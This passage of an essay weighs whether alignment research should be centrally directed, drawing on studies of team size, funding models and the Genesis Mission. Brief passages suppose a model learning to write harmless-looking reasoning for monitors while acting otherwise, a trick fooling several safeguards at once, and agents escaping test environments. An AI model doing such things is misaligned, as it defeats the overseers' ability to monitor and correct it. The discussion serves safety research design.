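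But there are few experienced alignment researchers, so gathering them in one place takes them away from others. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of people who could start new organizations, and it doesn't plan to train beginners. The Alignment Project has already lost people to Resolution, whose founders include UK AISI's chief scientist and some of the team that ran the fund.

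## Would central direction help alignment research?

No one has authority over alignment research as a whole, and people disagree about whether anyone should. The question is difficult partly because "central direction" can mean three powers: choosing which research gets done, controlling the money and computing power, or deciding whether a company may release a model. An alignment program could centralize one of these without the others.

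### Arguments for a director

Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI safety, such as the Foundation for American Innovation, can point to problems that arise from how different teams' work interacts. Suppose one team at a company monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, while another trains the model to write reasoning that reviewers like. Even if both teams did their jobs well, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else. This would be an interface failure like those on Atlas and Europa, and somebody responsible for the whole system would be more likely to anticipate it.

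Safety methods can also fail together. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three (0.1³). Now suppose that in 1 percent of cases the model uses a trick that fools every safeguard. Each safeguard can still miss 10 percent overall, but about 1.1 percent of dangerous actions now get past all three, roughly ten times as many as before.

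*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines overlaps of this kind in a sample of alignment techniques. Its analysis is exploratory, and it recommends prioritizing techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do. A team that has built one safeguard has little reason to compare it with others and may not know the others well enough to do so. But an independent group could make the comparison and publish the results without directing anyone's research. Authority would matter only if a company ignored the results, as ELDO's members could ignore the group that was supposed to make their rocket stages work together.

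A director could also set priorities and allocate computing power. With a separate supply of chips, a director would not depend, as Leike did, on a budget that other people reset every quarter. The best objection is that a government could buy plenty of chips for a director outside the companies, who might still end up studying older models than the ones that matter. OpenAI argues that much alignment work has to be tightly integrated with building and deploying models, because gradual deployment reveals problems early.

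Somebody also has to be able to stop a release. OpenAI's executives reportedly overrode warnings about monitoring because the models had to ship on time, and a director with legal authority could have overruled the executives. But the person who stops releases doesn't have to run the research, and a good reason to separate the jobs is that a director who has promised to solve alignment by a certain date is a poor judge of whether the solution is good enough.

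The case for central direction is stronger now that some alignment work resembles complex engineering. Companies need test environments that AI agents can't escape, monitors that can keep up with the agents, and controls on what the agents can access. Apollo's methods seem well suited to this work. Engineers can specify what a test environment must block, try to break out of it, and reject it if they succeed. If another team later changes the network, a change board can require a new test.

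They are less suited to the rest of the problem. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that progress toward general intelligence currently favors "operational rigor", since people can often improve a system by optimizing a suitable measure. Alignment depends more on clear concepts and on knowing what the evidence supports, because it also concerns what a system must not do. Besides good benchmark scores, it requires researchers to understand AI well enough to anticipate misaligned objectives. A director could reasonably set a deadline for building a monitor, but not for reaching that kind of understanding.

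### Whether anyone knows enough to direct it

In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) imagined AI scientists recognizing the danger late and starting a crash program with dozens of top researchers and a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Van Merwijk thought such a project would fail if it began in the conditions of March 2022, because the scientists lacked a common understanding of the problem and an adequate roadmap. Even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top scientists probably couldn't solve it in a few years, partly because conceptual work is hard to divide among many people.

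As one reader pointed out, physicists could calculate how long they would wait for a bomb, but nobody can do a similar calculation for alignment. Once the physicists knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and how fast a plant could separate it, they only had to divide. If a bomb needs 60 kilograms and a plant makes half a kilogram a day, the wait is 120 days. The project was harder than this suggests, since Groves's scientists were at first uncertain by a factor of ten, but they knew which two numbers they needed.

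Some of this has changed since 2022. Many more leading scientists take the danger seriously, and AI agents may make conceptual work easier to divide. But researchers still don't agree on a roadmap, and Resolution's founders don't expect any single approach to succeed.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and doubts that there is a definite goal at all. He argues that alignment presumes human intentions or values that are stable and identifiable enough to aim at, and that if someone specifies a concrete version, it isn't solvable. Where alignment appears solvable, he argues, solving it might not prevent the harm, because people and machines form complex systems whose interactions can cause trouble. For example, a thousand trading programs might each follow their owners' instructions and together crash a market.

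If Großmann is right, AI safety needs a permanent institution more than a crash program, since the work never ends. A forum post, *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, compares alignment to geopolitical stability or a happy marriage, which people must keep maintaining and renegotiating. A commenter replied that an automated system that was good at managing such things would be a solution in the relevant sense. That seems a fair answer to the claim that "solving alignment" is incoherent, but it doesn't help a director much, because somebody would still have to find out whether the system was good at this before relying on it.

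A director can help without being certain which approach will work, but needs to know more than the field's current division of money reflects. Suppose there are four approaches to alignment, only one can work, and the field funds them equally. The one that can work has a 30 percent chance of being ready in time with a quarter of the money, and a 70 percent chance with all of it. If a director gives all the money to one approach and has a probability *q* of choosing correctly, the chance of success is 0.7*q*, which is higher than 30 percent only if *q* is above about 43 percent. A director who chose at random would succeed 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without a director.

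Extra money may also help theoretical research less than it helps construction. If giving the right approach the whole budget raised its chance of success only from 30 to 40 percent, the director would have to pick correctly more than three times out of four to do better than by funding all four approaches. The director could instead start with all four and concentrate the money later, as RAND's economists advised, but this works only if the director can tell from early results which approach is best.

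### Friederich and Dung on the Manhattan Project framing

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung argue that calls to "solve the alignment problem" often rest on five assumptions, each of which may be false. They focus on public debate and decision-making, but all five assumptions also matter to anyone designing a research program.

| Assumption about alignment | What changes for a program if it is false |
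|---|---|
| It is binary, so a system is either aligned or not | Nobody can declare the work finished, and somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable |
| It is a natural kind, a category that exists in the world whatever people call it | Teams may be working on several different problems that don't need the same leader |
| It is mainly a technical and scientific problem | A technical director would be settling political questions, such as whose intentions an AI should follow |
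| It is realistically achievable | The program needs a plan for failure, including what companies may do in the meantime |
| It is clearly operationalizable, meaning that people can turn it into something they can test | The director has no acceptance test and may steer by a poor substitute |

A program could do without some of these. Missile reliability was a matter of degree, and the Air Force managed it by setting a target of 90 percent. Lacking a test would be much more serious, because a change board can't judge a proposal without knowing what the machine has to do.

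The assumption about natural kinds may be the easiest to overlook. NCI's planners hoped to prevent human leukemia by finding the virus behind it, but the virus that Gallo's group eventually found causes only a rare form. "Alignment" might also be one name for several problems. Getting an AI to do what its operator intends is a different task from working out what it ought to do, and both differ from keeping a large population of AI systems stable. One director could fund all three, but progress on one might not help the others.

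Friederich and Dung also argue that the framing may bias society toward developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. A program could have this effect if, for example, a famous director promised a solution by 2030. Companies could then plan their releases around that date, and politicians might worry less in the meantime. PERT reassured Congress about Polaris whether or not anyone used it. The project that van Merwijk imagined would also build the powerful AI as well as make it safe.

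The bias isn't inevitable. People who propose crash programs for alignment often want companies to slow down or stop while the research goes on. It matters whether releases depend on a date or on evidence, and Friederich and Dung's last assumption is a reminder that nobody has yet agreed on what evidence would be enough.

### Independent research as insurance

OpenAI argues for a research community that it doesn't direct. It says that companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and that fundamental breakthroughs on the way to more general AI could change the alignment problem. The methods companies now use might then not scale, and it would help if outsiders had already been doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work". The subjects it mentions include cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity theory.

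OpenAI has an interest in this argument, because a company that wants to run its own affairs has reason to prefer scattered outsiders to a powerful director. The argument is still good, because insurance is most valuable when everything else has gone wrong, and a theory that doesn't use today's methods might still work if those methods fail.

But separate teams don't always have different ideas. Researchers at fifty small organizations may read the same papers, test the same few models and apply to the same funder. A director who chose approaches for their different assumptions might get more variety than the field produces by itself. Groves kept several routes to the bomb going when he could have backed one. Few leaders, though, want to fund people who think their main plan is mistaken.

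Outsiders also have trouble judging which experts to back. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) analyze this with an economic model of contracts in which funders can't observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was. Funders therefore can't tell whether a project failed because the idea was bold or because the scientist didn't work hard enough. Scientists choose safe projects if funders reward only success, but protecting them from failure weakens their incentive to work hard.

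Even success is hard to recognize in alignment, so a government official choosing a director would mostly have to rely on reputation. Asking the leading experts doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to have their own approaches and may favor them. The virus program had a serious conflict of interest of this kind, because contractors helped review their own contracts.

Funders in a decentralized field still have to judge experts. At Coefficient Giving, two people can approve a typical grant. So the number of independent funders probably matters more than the number of teams. If one funder supports a hundred groups and misunderstands the problem, many of those groups may share its mistake. Five funders with different advisers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

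Dung's *Values in science and AI alignment research* argues that values strongly influence empirical alignment research and that the field manages this influence badly. It calls for researchers to state their values openly and accept criticism from inside and outside the field, including from the public. Groves's secrecy would have made that impossible, though a central program doesn't have to be secret. Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges* rejects the atomic comparison more broadly and calls for the AI community to repair its research norms instead of building a "super project".

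### Do small teams make more original discoveries?

Statistical studies of scientific teams might offer a more objective answer. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of the best-known study, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2019, used more than 65 million.

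The study measures how far a paper replaces the work it built on. The idea is that if a paper changes a field, later scientists cite it without bothering to cite its sources. For any paper, the disruption index is

D = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If *F* is 60, *B* is 20 and *R* is 20, the index is 0.4. If *F* and *B* trade places, it is −0.4, which means that the paper mostly developed existing ideas.

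As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Lone authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Some of the difference arises because large and small teams do different kinds of science, but nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists' work on teams of different sizes and allowed for the content of the papers.

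Even taken at face value, the study is an uncertain guide to alignment. The consistent exceptions to its finding were fields such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database of papers didn't cover. And small teams with money from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may write cautious proposals to please them, or that teams may have to stick to the plan that was funded. If so, a government can't get more original alignment research simply by dividing its money into small grants.

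Other researchers have since disputed the central finding. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) controlled for changes in citation habits and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they describe as the level of noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original result. They reproduced the positive trend but traced it to the critics' use of only five years of citations. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract attention, and their advantage reappeared with ten or more years of citations. Lin and colleagues also compared the five-year and twenty-year scores of the same 676,831 papers from 2005 and found nearly the same reversal, so it wasn't due to comparing papers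 from different years.

The newest challenge concerns reference lists. Large teams tend to cite more sources, and longer reference lists give later authors more chances to cite one of the same sources, which lowers the index. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined about 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. With this adjustment, disruption rose with team size whether they counted two years of citations or thirty, so the length of the citation window doesn't explain their result.

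Huang and Xie also devised a measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores. The average rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the new measure and the old index on papers that had won Nobel Prizes or other recognition. When a recognized paper and an ordinary one are picked at random, the new measure ranks the recognized paper higher 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index.

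This is an impressive improvement, but the new measure may partly reflect popularity. Suppose two papers each cite a source that 200 later papers also cite, and 5 percent of the papers citing each one also cite the source. If the first paper has 1,000 citations, its score against the source is (950 − 50)/(950 + 50 + 150), or 0.78. If the second has 100, its score is (95 − 5)/(95 + 5 + 195), or 0.31. Prizewinning papers and papers by large teams both tend to get many citations, so popularity could explain some of the new measure's success and some of the advantage it gives to large teams.

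Huang and Xie say their results aren't causal. They studied only papers, so the findings about patents and software may still stand. The evidence on team size is too unsettled to support either a large alignment laboratory or many small groups. It also has little bearing on central direction, because one director can oversee hundreds of small teams, and a paper with thirty authors may have had no director.

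### Leadership within teams

Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) address hierarchy more directly in *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*. They used 89,575 statements in which scientists reported who had done what on papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS One*. They counted anyone who conceived, designed, led, interpreted or wrote up the research as a leader, and measured a team's flatness by the share of its authors who were leaders. A team with three leaders among ten authors has a ratio of 0.3, which is fairly hierarchical.

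Most papers don't include these statements, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratio for 16.4 million papers without them. Flatter teams produced more novel combinations of ideas and had more influence after twenty years, while hierarchical teams developed existing ideas and got more citations in the first ten years. The pattern held when the same person moved between teams and when the analysis controlled for team size.

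These findings call for caution because the predicted ratios correlate with the reported ones at only 0.66, and Xu and colleagues say the causes remain unclear. Perhaps the kind of work determines the structure, because a routine project needs only one person to plan it. One of their outcome measures is also a reversed version of the disputed disruption index, though novelty and long-term citations don't depend on it.

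The ratio also measures who shares in the thinking on a paper. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses the ratio to study teams in East Asia, distinguishes it from managerial authority. A director could control the budget and still let junior researchers help design experiments. Los Alamos, for example, combined a formal hierarchy with its open colloquium. Xu and colleagues suggest spreading leading roles across large teams, which wouldn't require hiring or dismissing anyone.

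### Funding people instead of projects

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) supports selected people for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Grants from NIH, the main American funder of medical research, are usually for a particular project and have shorter review cycles.

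They compared HHMI's investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, and adjusted for differences in their earlier records. HHMI's support was associated with 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more in the top 1 percent by citations. HHMI's scientists also published more papers that few people cited, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. A more recent article, *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, likewise describes the HHMI scientists' results as more novel and more widely spread.

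HHMI chooses people it expects to do great things, and a statistical adjustment can't account for everything HHMI's judges notice. HHMI also gives these people generous funding, so their freedom may not fully explain their results. It picks from an established field in which experts can look at decades of published work. A funder of alignment research has fewer track records to examine, and there is less agreement about which past work was good.

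Still, this is probably the most useful of the three studies for someone designing an alignment program, because it compares funding rules that a manager could adopt. It gives some support for long grants without detailed milestones. Such grants don't require a scattered field, since HHMI is a single organization that chooses whom to support and then mostly leaves them alone.

### Central money and scattered teams

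The Genesis Mission, an American program that uses AI to speed up scientific research, shows how loosely people use the Manhattan Project comparison. President Trump's order launching it in November 2025 called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the program's structure turned out to be very different.

In July 2026 the government chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities led 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The projects involved 342 institutions. The largest project was a three-year, $60 million effort to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply.

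Stan (2026) reports in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The department's original call for projects offered $293 million, so most of the $5 billion is probably for other parts of the effort.

The program is partly centralized, in that the government sets the list of scientific challenges and the teams share a platform with AI models, software for running AI agents, and supercomputer time. In October the government gave a further $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, an average of about $13 million each. It also announced six more first-phase projects and put the first year's total at 297. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes an official saying that the second-phase teams had already shown what was possible.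 Putting more money into promising work after an early trial is close to what Nelson recommended.

The projects range from simulating a fusion device to designing enzymes. Dispersing them makes sense because they don't have to fit together into one machine. It is too early to say whether this works, and it will be hard to check whether the mission has met its aim of doubling American scientific productivity.

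An alignment program could copy this structure on a larger scale than the Alignment Project. Its main weakness would be that, like all funders, it couldn't make a company use the results. If a team discovered that a common training method was dangerous, the program's director could do little except publish the finding.

### Shared computing and testing

A second design would centralize the resources researchers need, but not the choice of what to research. A public laboratory could run a large computing cluster, negotiate access to the companies' newest models and keep those models secure. It could also maintain a collection of models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so that every new method of detecting misbehavior could be tested on the same ones.

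A manager can run a computing service or a collection of test models well even when nobody knows which theory of alignment is right. With these services, small groups would no longer have to negotiate separately with every company. The virus program's widely praised supply of purified viruses was a similar service.

If every team improves its method until it catches the same fifty misbehaving models, all the methods may miss a misbehaving model that isn't in the test. The laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping some test models secret, replacing them regularly and paying rival teams to build new ones. It would also need strong rules about who gets computing time, because the temptation to ration it among friends would be even greater than it was with the virus program's materials.

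### Strict control of deployment with free research

The third design would put authority where mistakes are most dangerous. Researchers could pursue whatever ideas they liked, but a company would need approval from an independent board before it deployed a powerful new model or made a major change to one already in use. The board would resemble Apollo's change boards, except that the company couldn't rewrite the rules.

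This is less demanding for the people in charge than directing research. A board has to judge whether a company has given good enough reasons to believe that a particular system is safe, which doesn't require knowing how to align a superintelligent system, and it can put the burden of proof on the company. If the board backs the wrong theory of alignment, researchers elsewhere can keep working on the right one. Friederich and Dung's worry about haste would also matter less, because a promise to solve alignment by 2030 wouldn't entitle anyone to release a system that year.

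But the board would have to make every decision without an agreed test. It could officially approve dangerous models if its standards were too low, or never approve anything if they were too high. Overly high standards would also give companies a strong incentive to move abroad or keep their best models for internal use. The board couldn't speed up a solution either, so it would need to be combined with one of the other designs.

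The board would also have to start its work early, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Its control of deployment would therefore have to cover training and internal use, which would mean deciding which experiments the companies' own researchers could run. Some of those experiments would be alignment research, so that research would not be entirely free of the board's control.
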